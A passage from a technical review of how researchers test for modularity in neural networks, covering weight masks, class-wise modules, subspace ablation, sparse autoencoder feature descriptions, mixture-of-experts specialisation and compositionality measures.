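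A mask could also lower accuracy by cutting the connections to the "aeroplane" logit, which would show only that the logit belongs to aeroplanes. To prevent this, the researchers took the switches for the output layer from the control mask. Any loss of accuracy must then come from earlier layers, which detect features.

In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, depending on the class. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network that is normally 93% accurate, it fell by almost 100%. Accuracy on the other nine classes hardly changed. This separation is much sharper than the one Hod and colleagues found by clustering.

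When the mask removed the weights specific to "aeroplane", the networks classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because images of all three often have a blue background. Removing the weights for other classes led the networks to confuse cats with dogs, and cars with trucks, which share wheels and roads. The patterns were similar across the networks, so they probably reflect the images more than the architecture. They also fit the idea that a class depends on some shared features and some of its own. When the mask removes the class's own features, the shared ones still narrow the answer down to a few similar classes.

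The small network depended more on class-specific weights when the researchers trained it with dropout. Zhou and colleagues found that after they added dropout to a layer, removing a single unit from it did much less harm to the class that the removal affected most. The two results are compatible if dropout leads a network to store class-specific features in near-copies, as Lange and colleagues' results suggest. Removing one unit would then do little because the other copies remain, but a mask can remove all the copies at once.

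The missing weights aren't necessarily exclusive to one class. When a mask trains on the nine classes other than "aeroplane", "aeroplane" is never the right answer, so anything that lowers its probability reduces the loss. Training therefore favours removing weights that support "aeroplane", even if they also help a little with birds. Csordás and colleagues report that removing the weights specific to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa, as we would expect if masks reduce the loss by removing a competing class. The result shows that the network has weights that are necessary for one class but not for the other nine. It doesn't show that the other nine never use them, or that these weights could recognise an aeroplane by themselves.

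### One module per class

Software engineers study this problem because they want to change one part of a program without rebuilding the rest. Adding or removing a class in an ordinary classifier usually means retraining it. Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, proposed splitting a trained network into one module per output class. Each module is a smaller network that classifies whether an input belongs to its class, such as whether an image shows a 3.

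One method builds a module for the digit 3 by running examples of 3s through the network and removing connections to units that stay inactive on them. A module made only from 3s tends to classify every image as a 3, so the method also uses examples of other digits to restore the parts needed to reject them. It then merges the nine other outputs into a single "not 3" output. To classify an image, the method runs all the modules and chooses the digit whose module gives its own digit the highest score.

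Pan and Rajan tested this on fully connected networks for handwritten digits, letters, Japanese characters and pictures of clothes. The recombined modules were at least as accurate as the original networks. Pan and Rajan could also combine modules from different networks into a new classifier, or replace a weak module with a better one, without retraining.

In 2022 they extended the method to convolutional networks, which are harder to split because each set of weights applies at every position in the image. With ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, splitting and recombining the network lowered accuracy by 1.77 points on average, and building a classifier from reused or replaced modules lowered it by 2.3 points. They estimated that reuse and replacement also emitted about 37 times less carbon than training from scratch.

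Modules can be accurate without being separate, because each can keep a copy of whatever it needs. In *Modularizing while Training*, Binhang Qi and colleagues (2024) measure how many of the network's kernels a module retains, where a kernel is the set of weights that produces one channel. Modules that an earlier method had extracted from trained networks kept about 57% of the kernels on average. In a network with ten classes, the average kernel would then appear in between five and six of the ten modules. Most of the kernels in such a module are therefore used for recognising images in general.

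Qi and colleagues reduced the overlap by adding two terms to the training loss. One rewards the use of the same kernels for images of the same class, and the other penalises it for images of different classes. Their modules kept only 14.6% of the kernels, so the average kernel appeared in about 1.5 of the ten modules. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the earlier method, and training and splitting together took about half as long. Classifiers evidently don't need to share kernels between classes as much as they usually do. But the training used the labels to push the classes apart, so the result reveals little about how an ordinary network is organised.

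### Information relays

Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami (2023) search for class-specific groups with information theory instead of trained switches. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, they start from the idea that a group of units can carry information about a digit that never reaches the answer. A group that does the work has to pass the information on. They define the relay information of a group $R$ as

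$$I_R = H(X_{\text{in}};\,X_{\text{out}};\,Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

where $X_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $X_{\text{out}}$ is the output, $Y_R$ is the activity of the group, and $Y_0$ is the activity of the other units in the layer. The formula measures the information that the input, the group and the output all share, after removing whatever the other units already account for. In a network with one hidden layer, the output depends only on that layer. So once $Y_0$ is fixed, any remaining information in the output must have come through the group.

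Checking every group is impractical, so the researchers use a greedy search. They start with the whole hidden layer and repeatedly discard the unit whose removal reduces relay information least. Running the search separately for each digit ranks the units that relay information about that digit. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, switching off groups with more relay information had a larger effect.

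Relay information combines an upstream and a downstream requirement in one number, much as Han and colleagues' unit score does. It misses duplicated units, since a unit with an exact copy elsewhere in the layer has no relay information by itself. It is also hard to scale, because estimating shared information requires counting how often each pattern of activity occurs. Even 20 on-off units have about a million possible patterns, far more than MNIST has images.

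### Modules that compete for images

Baptiste Rossigneux and Karim Haroun use labels less directly. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, published in August 2026, they divide a layer into groups of units that compete for each image. Only the group with the strongest total activity stays on, and the others output zero. The network learns which groups respond to which images without anyone assigning classes to groups.

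The danger is that one group wins every time. The researchers therefore add two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q(x_i))}_{\text{a clear winner for each image}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{all groups win equally often}}$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the groups' activity on image $x_i$, converted into probabilities, $\bar q$ is the average of these probabilities over a batch of $B$ images, and $H$ is the entropy. Neither term uses class labels, which enter only through the usual classification loss.

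They tested this on 100 classes from ImageNet, with a small convolutional network and four groups in one of its fully connected layers. Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. To measure specialisation, they calculated the mutual information between an image's class and its winning group. This is zero if the two are independent, and at most $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, with four groups. It was 0.65 with competition and 0.04 in an ordinary network divided into four arbitrary groups. Networks trained by Golechha and colleagues' method, which separates the weights, reached only 0.05.

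The groups also correspond to recognisable categories, such as dogs or vehicles. Classes from the same broad category went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. Networks with 8 or 16 groups tended to divide the earlier groups more finely, even though the researchers trained each network separately. Competition worked best in later layers, which fits the evidence that early features serve many classes.

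The lesion experiments are less convincing. For each group, Rossigneux and Haroun treated the classes it usually wins as its own. They then removed the group and compared the damage to those classes with the damage to all the others.

| Network | Layer | Accuracy lost on the group's own classes | Accuracy lost on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing groups | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
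| Competing groups | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary network | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary network | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Separated weights | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Separated weights | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |

In the second layer, the competing groups were hardly more specialised by this test than arbitrary groups in an ordinary network. We would expect them to have an advantage, since a group that wins only certain images can't contribute to the others. They did clearly better in the third layer. The network with separated weights had a larger gap in the second layer, but its groups were very uneven, with one owning 69 of the 100 classes there and 86 in the third layer. These figures come from one training run per network, so small differences don't mean much.

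In a variation, the researchers kept the two extra terms but left all the groups on during training. The strongest group still indicated the class, but accuracy fell when they then kept only that group, because the groups had learned to rely on each other. Here too, a group that responds to a category can't necessarily recognise it alone, and whether it can depends on how the network was trained.

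### Why labels find what clustering misses

Clustering and label-guided searches give different results partly because they select parts of the network by different criteria. A clustering algorithm puts each unit in exactly one group, based on the main way in which units differ, which in most layers seems to be the kind of feature they detect. If recognising cars requires a wheel detector, a windscreen detector and a few weights specific to cars, these may sit in three different clusters, and removing any one cluster will damage several classes. A label-guided search that starts from "car" can collect all three. It can also separate weights that belong to the same unit, which clustering units cannot do.

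Using labels also gives the search far more freedom to find a mask that performs the subtask. Csordás and colleagues' small image network has about 390,000 weights, so there are $2^{390{,}000}$ possible masks. A mask that performs a subtask well may select a part that the network already used for it, or it may combine weights into something that the network never computed as a unit. Béna and Goodman warned about the second possibility, and Hattie Zhou and colleagues demonstrated it in 2019 in networks with random weights.

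Csordás and colleagues give reasons to think that their masks mostly reveal existing parts. Their networks are fully trained, and each subtask comes from the training data, so keeping the weights that already do the job should be the easiest way for a mask to do well. They also tested this by applying a mask to only the early layers or only the late ones. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. In most cases, including the small image network, accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was a very large network for an arithmetic task, and a smaller version behaved like the rest.

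This is decent evidence that the masked layers still represent information in much the same way. It doesn't address the worry about exclusivity, because a mask could preserve the representation and still remove weights needed for other classes.

Another useful control would be to repeat the whole procedure on untrained weights. A researcher would learn a control mask for all ten classes, learn another for nine, and see whether accuracy on the tenth falls as sharply as in a trained network. If it does, the sharp fall comes from the way masks are trained and isn't evidence that the network had learned a part for each class.

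The other check is to use random labels. Filan and colleagues' noise experiments showed that a network can memorise pictures with shuffled labels. Its "aeroplane" class would be an arbitrary collection of images, with no wings or blue sky in common. If leaving out this class produced the same fall in accuracy as leaving out a real one, then finding weights that only one class needs would not be evidence that those weights detect anything meaningful. The same check would work for methods that extract one module per class. A researcher could try to extract a module that distinguishes a random half of the cats and a random half of the trucks from all other images. If this module were as small and as accurate as the one for "cat", she would have little reason to think that the "cat" module existed before she looked for it.

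## Looking for modules in directions of activity instead of neurons

A weight mask can separate two functions that share a unit if they use different weights. But two functions might share nearly all their units and weights and still be separate, because each has its own pattern of activity across the units. To look for such patterns, researchers treat a layer's activity as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern, such as "unit 1 goes up and unit 2 goes down by the same amount". A module could then be a subspace (a set of directions) that doesn't correspond to any particular units.

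### Two functions in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, and later layers need two independent quantities from it, $a$ and $b$. The simplest arrangement is for each unit to carry one of them. If we rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees, the activations become

$$h_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}$$

Each unit now responds to both quantities, which is a simple case of mixed selectivity. The layer still contains the same information, because later layers can compute $a$ as $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b$ as $(h_2-h_1)/\sqrt2$. But the effect of a lesion depends on whether we remove a unit or a direction. To remove a unit-length direction $v$, we replace the activity $h$ with $h - (h\cdot v)\,v$.

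| What we remove | Later layers' value for $a$ | Later layers' value for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $a$ | $b$ |
| Unit 1 | $(a+b)/2$ | $(a+b)/2$ |
| Unit 2 | $(a-b)/2$ | $(b-a)/2$ |
| The direction in which both units rise together | 0 | $b$ |
| The direction in which unit 2 rises and unit 1 falls | $a$ | 0 |

Removing either unit damages both quantities, so a researcher who lesioned only units would conclude that the layer has no modules. Removing each direction separately gives a perfect double dissociation.

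In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Reading off the first feature then gives $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$, so the other two interfere with it whenever they are present. No rotation can give each feature its own dimension, and removing one feature's direction always changes the other two.

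Saha and colleagues point out that mixed selectivity and superposition describe only how a layer stores information. Testing whether one function can fail while another survives requires lesions.

### Recurrent networks that learn many tasks

Much of this debate concerns recurrent networks, whose units receive their own previous activity at every time step along with any new input. Neuroscientists train them on the kinds of task they give to monkeys. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained single networks on 20 such tasks and measured how much each unit's activity varied between trials of each task. For two tasks $A$ and $B$, they calculated a unit's fractional task variance:

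$$\text{FTV}_i = \frac{\text{Var}_A(h_i)-\text{Var}_B(h_i)}{\text{Var}_A(h_i)+\text{Var}_B(h_i)}$$

This measure is 1 if the unit's activity varies only during task $A$, −1 if it varies only during task $B$, and 0 if it varies equally in both. In networks whose units have only positive activations, units with similar roles formed clusters. In networks that used the tanh function, whose output runs from −1 to 1, the units didn't form clear clusters. Yang and colleagues suggested that it might be better to study the activity of those networks as a whole.

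In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for recurring patterns in how activity changes over time, which they call dynamical motifs. In one task, the network must remember a direction through a delay and then respond in that direction. The trained network stores the direction as a position on a ring of nearly stable states. During the delay, the ring lies in directions of activity that don't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring tilts so that the stored position drives the response.

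They then trained a network on this task together with a version that requires the opposite response. The activity for the two tasks diverged while the stimulus was visible, but both tasks used the same ring afterwards. Networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so a shortage of units can't explain the sharing. In networks trained on 15 tasks with only positive activations, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and lesioning a cluster impaired specific parts of the network's performance. Each of these modules does a step used in several tasks, rather than one whole task.

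Brains may also share directions of activity between tasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same subspaces of neural activity represented the relevant information in more than one task. How much the subspaces overlap seems to depend on what the tasks require. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports that 20 artificial networks trained on five economic choice tasks had largely overlapping subspaces for four of them. The subspace for the fifth was nearly separate, and that task needs working memory because it presents its options one after another.

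### Three tests, from strict to permissive

Saha and colleagues wanted to know whether tanh networks have modules that don't line up with single units, as Driscoll and colleagues had suggested. They multiply a layer's activity $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

The first block should contain what function $A$ needs, the second what function $B$ needs, and the third everything else. They allow $Q$ increasing amounts of freedom:

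- A permutation only reorders the units, so it succeeds only if separate units serve the two functions.
- A rotation (an orthogonal matrix) can also find functions that are spread over the same units, as in the example with $a$ and $b$, provided that their directions are at right angles.
- An invertible linear map can also separate directions that aren't at right angles. If $h_1 = a+b$ and $h_2 = b$, no rotation separates the two quantities, but the map $z_1 = h_1-h_2$, $z_2 = h_2$ does.

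Every permutation counts as a rotation in this scheme, and every rotation is an invertible linear map. The third test needs a limit because a map could separate two almost identical directions by greatly magnifying the small difference between them. Saha and colleagues therefore restrict the map's condition number, the ratio of the most it stretches any direction to the least.

For the recurrent networks, the researchers learn $Q$ by training it together with two linear readouts, one that must produce the right answers for task $A$ from $z_A$ alone and one that must do so for task $B$ from $z_B$ alone. The search for a rotation starts from the units with the most extreme fractional task variance, and the search for a linear map starts from the best rotation. During training, they regularly save the version of $Q$ that seems to separate the tasks best.

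This training ensures only that each block is sufficient for its task. To find out whether the network depends on a block, the researchers run it on new trials, set the block to zero at every time step, and convert the result back into ordinary activations. They then calculate a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\!\left(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{own}},\Delta_B^{\text{own}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{other}},\Delta_B^{\text{other}}),\; 0\right)$$

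Here $\Delta_A^{\text{own}}$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing $A$'s own block, and $\Delta_A^{\text{other}}$ is the fall after removing $B$'s block. Suppose removing block $A$ lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task $A$ and 10 on task $B$, and removing block $B$ lowers it by 50 on task $B$ and 5 on task $A$. The index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. It subtracts the larger side effect from the smaller intended effect, so one very selective lesion can't produce a high score by itself.

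### A double dissociation that unit lesions miss

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks from the 2019 study. Some networks used tanh and others used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that is always positive. Both kinds reached over 95% accuracy on every task. The researchers mainly compared a task that requires responding opposite to a stimulus with a task that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They chose this pair because the tasks share no computation.

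| | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units specialised for one task (FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5) | 74% | 30% |
| DDI, units chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| DDI, rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| DDI, linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better way to assign the tanh network's units raised its score only to 0.08. So the network has largely separate mechanisms for the two tasks, but lesioning single units or groups of units can't reveal them. The 0.47 result may be somewhat optimistic because it is the best over all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits tried. The searches also don't always find the best solution. The softplus network scored slightly lower with a linear map than with a rotation, even though rotations are a special case of linear maps and the best linear map therefore can't be worse.

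The second experiment used a larger set of ten tanh networks, which received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, along with a context signal indicating which one to report. Linear maps gave a double dissociation, but single units and rotations did not.

| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
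| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 50% |

Removing the motion subspace lowers the motion score almost to chance and has little effect on colour. The last lesion lowers both scores by about 15 points, so the two tasks also depend on activity outside their own subspaces.

For comparison, the researchers used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence. It explained 77% of the variance, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Upstream and downstream measures therefore differ for directions as they do for units, since a researcher can read motion from this direction but the network doesn't need it to answer correctly.

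### Whether the search creates the modules

A search with this much freedom might find a double dissociation in any network, so Saha and colleagues tested this on the motion and colour networks. For each learned map, they made 100 random maps that stretch the space by the same amounts but in different directions. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

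As another check, the researchers tested tasks that share a computation. They paired the task of reporting the stronger stimulus with a version that adds a delay, and with a version that adds irrelevant stimuli. The index was at most 0.05 for either pair, even with the most favourable settings. The method evidently doesn't separate every pair of tasks, and it fails where we would expect if networks reuse parts, as Driscoll and colleagues found they do.

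These controls make it unlikely that the search itself created the dissociations in the recurrent networks, but they don't show that such networks are modular in general. The researchers report results for three of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven tasks, and only the pair chosen for having nothing in common dissociated.

### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues also applied the three tests to image and language models. These experiments test whether inputs that share a property are close together in the subspace for that property. They don't lesion the models, although the paper's abstract describes the results as dissociations "under subspace ablation".

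For images, the two functions are content (what a picture shows) and style (its colours and texture). The researchers redrew 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. They trained the map so that two pictures of the same scene are close together in the content block and two pictures in the same style are close together in the style block. The loss for each block is

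$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{\exp\!\left(\text{sim}(z(x_i),z(x_i^{+}))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\left(\text{sim}(z(x_i),z(x_j^{-}))/\tau\right)}$$

where $x_i^+$ is a picture that shares the relevant property with $x_i$, the $x_j^-$ are other pictures, sim measures similarity, and $\tau$ sets how heavily the closest pictures count. The loss falls when a picture is more similar to its partner than to the others.

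For language, they used sentences with the same meaning but different wording, and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. They then looked up each test input's nearest neighbour in both subspaces. Each score below is $(r-w)/r$, where $r$ is how often the neighbour in the intended subspace has the right property and $w$ is how often the neighbour in the other subspace does. A score of 0 means the two rates are equal, and 1 means the neighbour in the other subspace never has the right property.

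| Map | Content | Style | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The image results are for Swin-Base, an image transformer, and the language results are for GPT-2 XL. Subspaces separate the properties far better than groups of units do, but the separation of content is incomplete. A score of 0.31 means the style subspace still finds a picture with the right content 69% as often as the content subspace. Most other image models gave similar results. The main exception was the ResNet family, where even a linear map hardly separated style from content.

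For Swin-Base, the researchers shuffled the content and style labels and retrained the map, and the scores fell to about zero. They also tried to separate the exact content of digit images from the digit's class, which failed as expected, because the content determines the class. They describe no equivalent control for the language models, where part of the result may come from words that paraphrases share.

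Comparing against shuffled labels can't show whether the structure comes from the network or the pictures, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and regularities in the pictures. Pictures in the same style have similar colours and textures, so a linear map might partly separate style from content even in an untrained network. Training the same map on an untrained Swin-Base would show how much of the separation the network had learned. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace as a next step, to check whether the model fails to recognise objects but can still judge texture. Until someone does this, the image and language results show that the information is separable, not that the model uses it separately.

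The subspaces differ in how well they predict brain scans. The style subspace was better at predicting activity in early visual areas, and the content subspace was better for later areas associated with recognising objects. In the human language network, the meaning subspace predicted activity better than the grammar subspace, but the model's complete activity predicted it best.

### Sparse autoencoders and the two kinds of description

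The search for $Q$ requires a researcher to name two functions in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't, and it can also handle superposition because it has more components than the layer has dimensions. It consists of two steps:

$$c = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step converts the layer's activity $x$ into a long list of component activations $c$, nearly all of them zero. The second step approximates $x$ by adding up one direction for each active component. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active components. Ideally, each component then corresponds to one feature, but training does not guarantee this.

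Researchers still have to work out what each component does, and they can use its inputs or its outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on the text that most activates a component with descriptions based on the words it promotes. To find the promoted words, they either multiplied the component's direction by the model's final matrix, which gives a logit for every token, or amplified the component and recorded which logits changed most.

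They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the component and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five caused higher activation on average. For the output test, they amplified the component while the model wrote text, did the same with two random components, and gave another model all three sets of text. The description passed if that model matched it to the right set, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

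Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, while those based on the final matrix did better on the output test. For neurons in a version of Llama-3.1, 85.6% of the descriptions based on activating text passed the input test, compared with 71.2% of those based on the final matrix. For autoencoder components of Google's Gemma-2, 56.5% of the descriptions based on the final matrix passed the output test, compared with 49.2% of those based on activating text. Combining both sources generally gave the best descriptions, with gains of 6% to 10% for Gemma-2.

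The researchers also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma-2 components. The descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. They found no clear relation for the remaining 13%, such as a component that responded to political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. The sample included only components whose descriptions had passed both tests, so it doesn't show how often the two agree across all components.

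Descriptions based on activating text also depend on the text researchers have. Some components seem "dead" because nothing in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 of these, using the words each component promotes. The prompts activated 62% of the components from the model's main stream of activity, but only 9% of those from its MLP layers (the fully connected layers inside a transformer).

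### Few components score highly on both sides

Arad and colleagues replaced descriptions with two numbers. They first list the 20 tokens that a component's direction points to most strongly when multiplied by the final matrix. The input score is the share of the component's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplify the component after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and calculate

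$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the best-ranked token from the list, $r$ is its rank among all tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is close to 1 if amplifying the component makes the model almost certain to produce that token.

They scored 100 components from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, 6,800 in total. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, this reversed. In between, both scores were low. Very few components scored high on both. One early component fired on the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a later component with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the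 model write fluently about hair.

The input score measures whether the tokens that activate a component are the same as the tokens it points to. The name is misleading because the score doesn't measure how consistently the component responds to its input. A component that always fires on "an" and promotes words starting with a vowel would score close to zero, although its input is easy to describe. A low input score in a late layer therefore shows only that a description of the component's input would not predict its output, and the input may still be easy to describe.

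Arad and colleagues used the AxBench benchmark to measure how much selecting components by their output score improves steering. AxBench compares ways of making a model write about a chosen concept while staying fluent and following its instructions.

| Method, on Gemma-2-9B | Score, layer 20 | Score, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder components, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder components, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
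| Only components with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The researchers describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right relative to the original result. Their own rerun is the fairer comparison, and relative to that the improvement is a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. Selection also removes the concepts whose components score badly, while the figures for the other methods include every concept. Even with selection, steering works much less well than asking the model.

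*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the components whose activity correlates best with a behaviour isn't the best strategy for steering. Autoencoders often split one feature among several similar components, and some that miss the cut-off steer about as well as those chosen. The natural unit for steering may therefore be a small group of components, which is closer to a module than a single component is. *From Input to Output* describes each component as a mapping from what activates it to what it changes, instead of merging the two into one label.

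### What experts specialise in

Some language models have modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for every token. The output of the layer is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $T$ is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. Designers use this arrangement mainly because it saves computation. Since the experts are separate, it would be convenient if each one had a recognisable job, such as medicine or French. But the developers of Mixtral, an early open model of this kind, found no obvious relation between experts and topics. Other researchers have argued that experts specialise in particular tokens or in grammar.

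In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose that each expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics. They call this superposed specialisation, by analogy with units that store several features. For each expert in two open models, they found the 20 autoencoder components that best predicted when the router would choose it. They wrote a description of each component, grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters, and counted how many clusters each expert covered.

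Experts spanned an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. The average would be 1 if each expert covered one topic, and about 16.6 if the components were assigned at random. One expert was active both for instructions to a C compiler and for herbs and spices. However, an average of 1 is a very strict test of the theory that each expert covers one topic, because with 50 clusters, a broad subject like medicine could easily cover several. An expert that spanned five or six might still have a coherent topic. An average near 11 is harder to explain this way, but it is also well below the random figure, so experts have some coherence.

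Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such mixtures, though they didn't test either by changing how a model is trained. First, topics that rarely appear in the same text can share an expert with little interference. Second, training usually penalises models for overusing some experts. If a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router can avoid this penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts.

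They also used the components to write a description of each expert, then tested whether another language model could use that description to predict when the router would choose the expert. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.

| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
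| Text where the expert's output is largest, and the words it promotes | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Autoencoder components (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| (Always predicting that the router chooses the expert) | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Descriptions that list several narrow topics therefore predict routing better than the alternatives, but a score of 0.49 still leaves many errors.

The second method in the table comes from Herbst, Wermter and Lee's *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They reach a different conclusion, arguing that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Most of their descriptions scored above 0.8, but the test used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and a more lenient standard for a match. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on that test, so the figures aren't comparable.

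Herbst and colleagues also found that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts from only a few neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, classifiers using a single neuron often did nearly as well as those using many, but this was not so in ordinary models. The difference was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Part of the difference may come from the test, because they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it and kept the best result from all the experts and layers. An ordinary model has only one candidate per layer and no router to narrow its inputs.

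The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. An expert could contain one neuron only for compiler instructions and another only for spices, so its neurons would be easy to describe even though the expert has no single topic. Their methods also differ, since Lasy and colleagues describe what sends a token to an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues choose their examples by the size of the expert's output and include the words it promotes.

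Lesions of experts have selective effects. Lasy and colleagues cite one study that removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code, and another in which switching off a few experts controlled whether the model refused unsafe requests. These results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but the expert may also do many other things. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether the router groups tokens that have similar content or tokens that need similar processing. If it groups them by processing, compiler instructions and spices might share an expert because the model has to do something similar with both, and no description based only on the text would reveal that similarity.

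## Testing whether networks build solutions from reusable parts

Selective lesions can show that a network has separate parts, but not that it combines them to solve larger problems or reuses a part when the same step comes up elsewhere. Researchers who call a network compositional may mean any of three things. The first, about representations, is that the network forms its representation of a blue circle from representations of "blue" and "circle". The second, about computation, is that one subnetwork checks the colour and another checks the shape. The third, about behaviour, is that a network shown only blue squares and red circles can recognise a blue circle.

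Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the others. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, give the example of a system that represents colour and shape separately but assumes that blue things are very rare. It might call a blue circle red, and so fail a test of new combinations despite having the right structure. A network could also pass such a test without that structure if the new combinations resemble examples it has memorised.

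### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a measure for the claim about representations. The researcher supplies an analysis of each input into parts (the "tree"), a rule for combining parts, such as addition, and a measure of distance. An algorithm then searches for one vector per part, so that the combined vectors come as close as possible to the representations the network actually produces. The tree reconstruction error is the average distance that remains:

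$$\text{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta\!\left(f(x_i),\,\hat f(d_i)\right)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's representation of input $x_i$, $d_i$ is the analysis of that input into parts, $\hat f(d_i)$ is the best reconstruction from the parts, and $\delta$ is the distance.

Suppose two networks each represent an object by a single number, and we combine parts by adding them.

| Object | Network A | Reconstruction (colour + shape) | Network B | Reconstruction (colour + shape) |
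|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Red square | 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Blue square | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 7 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Average error | | 0 | | 1 |

In network A, changing a circle into a square adds 2, whatever the colour. In network B, the same change adds 2 to a red object and 6 to a blue one, so no choice of numbers for the four parts can fit all four objects. The lowest possible average error is 1.

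The result depends on the combination rule. Andreas proves that if every input has its own analysis and the rule can be anything, some rule always gives an error of zero, because it can list the right answer for each combination. The researcher must therefore choose a restricted rule in advance. A high error might then mean only that the network combines its parts in some other way.

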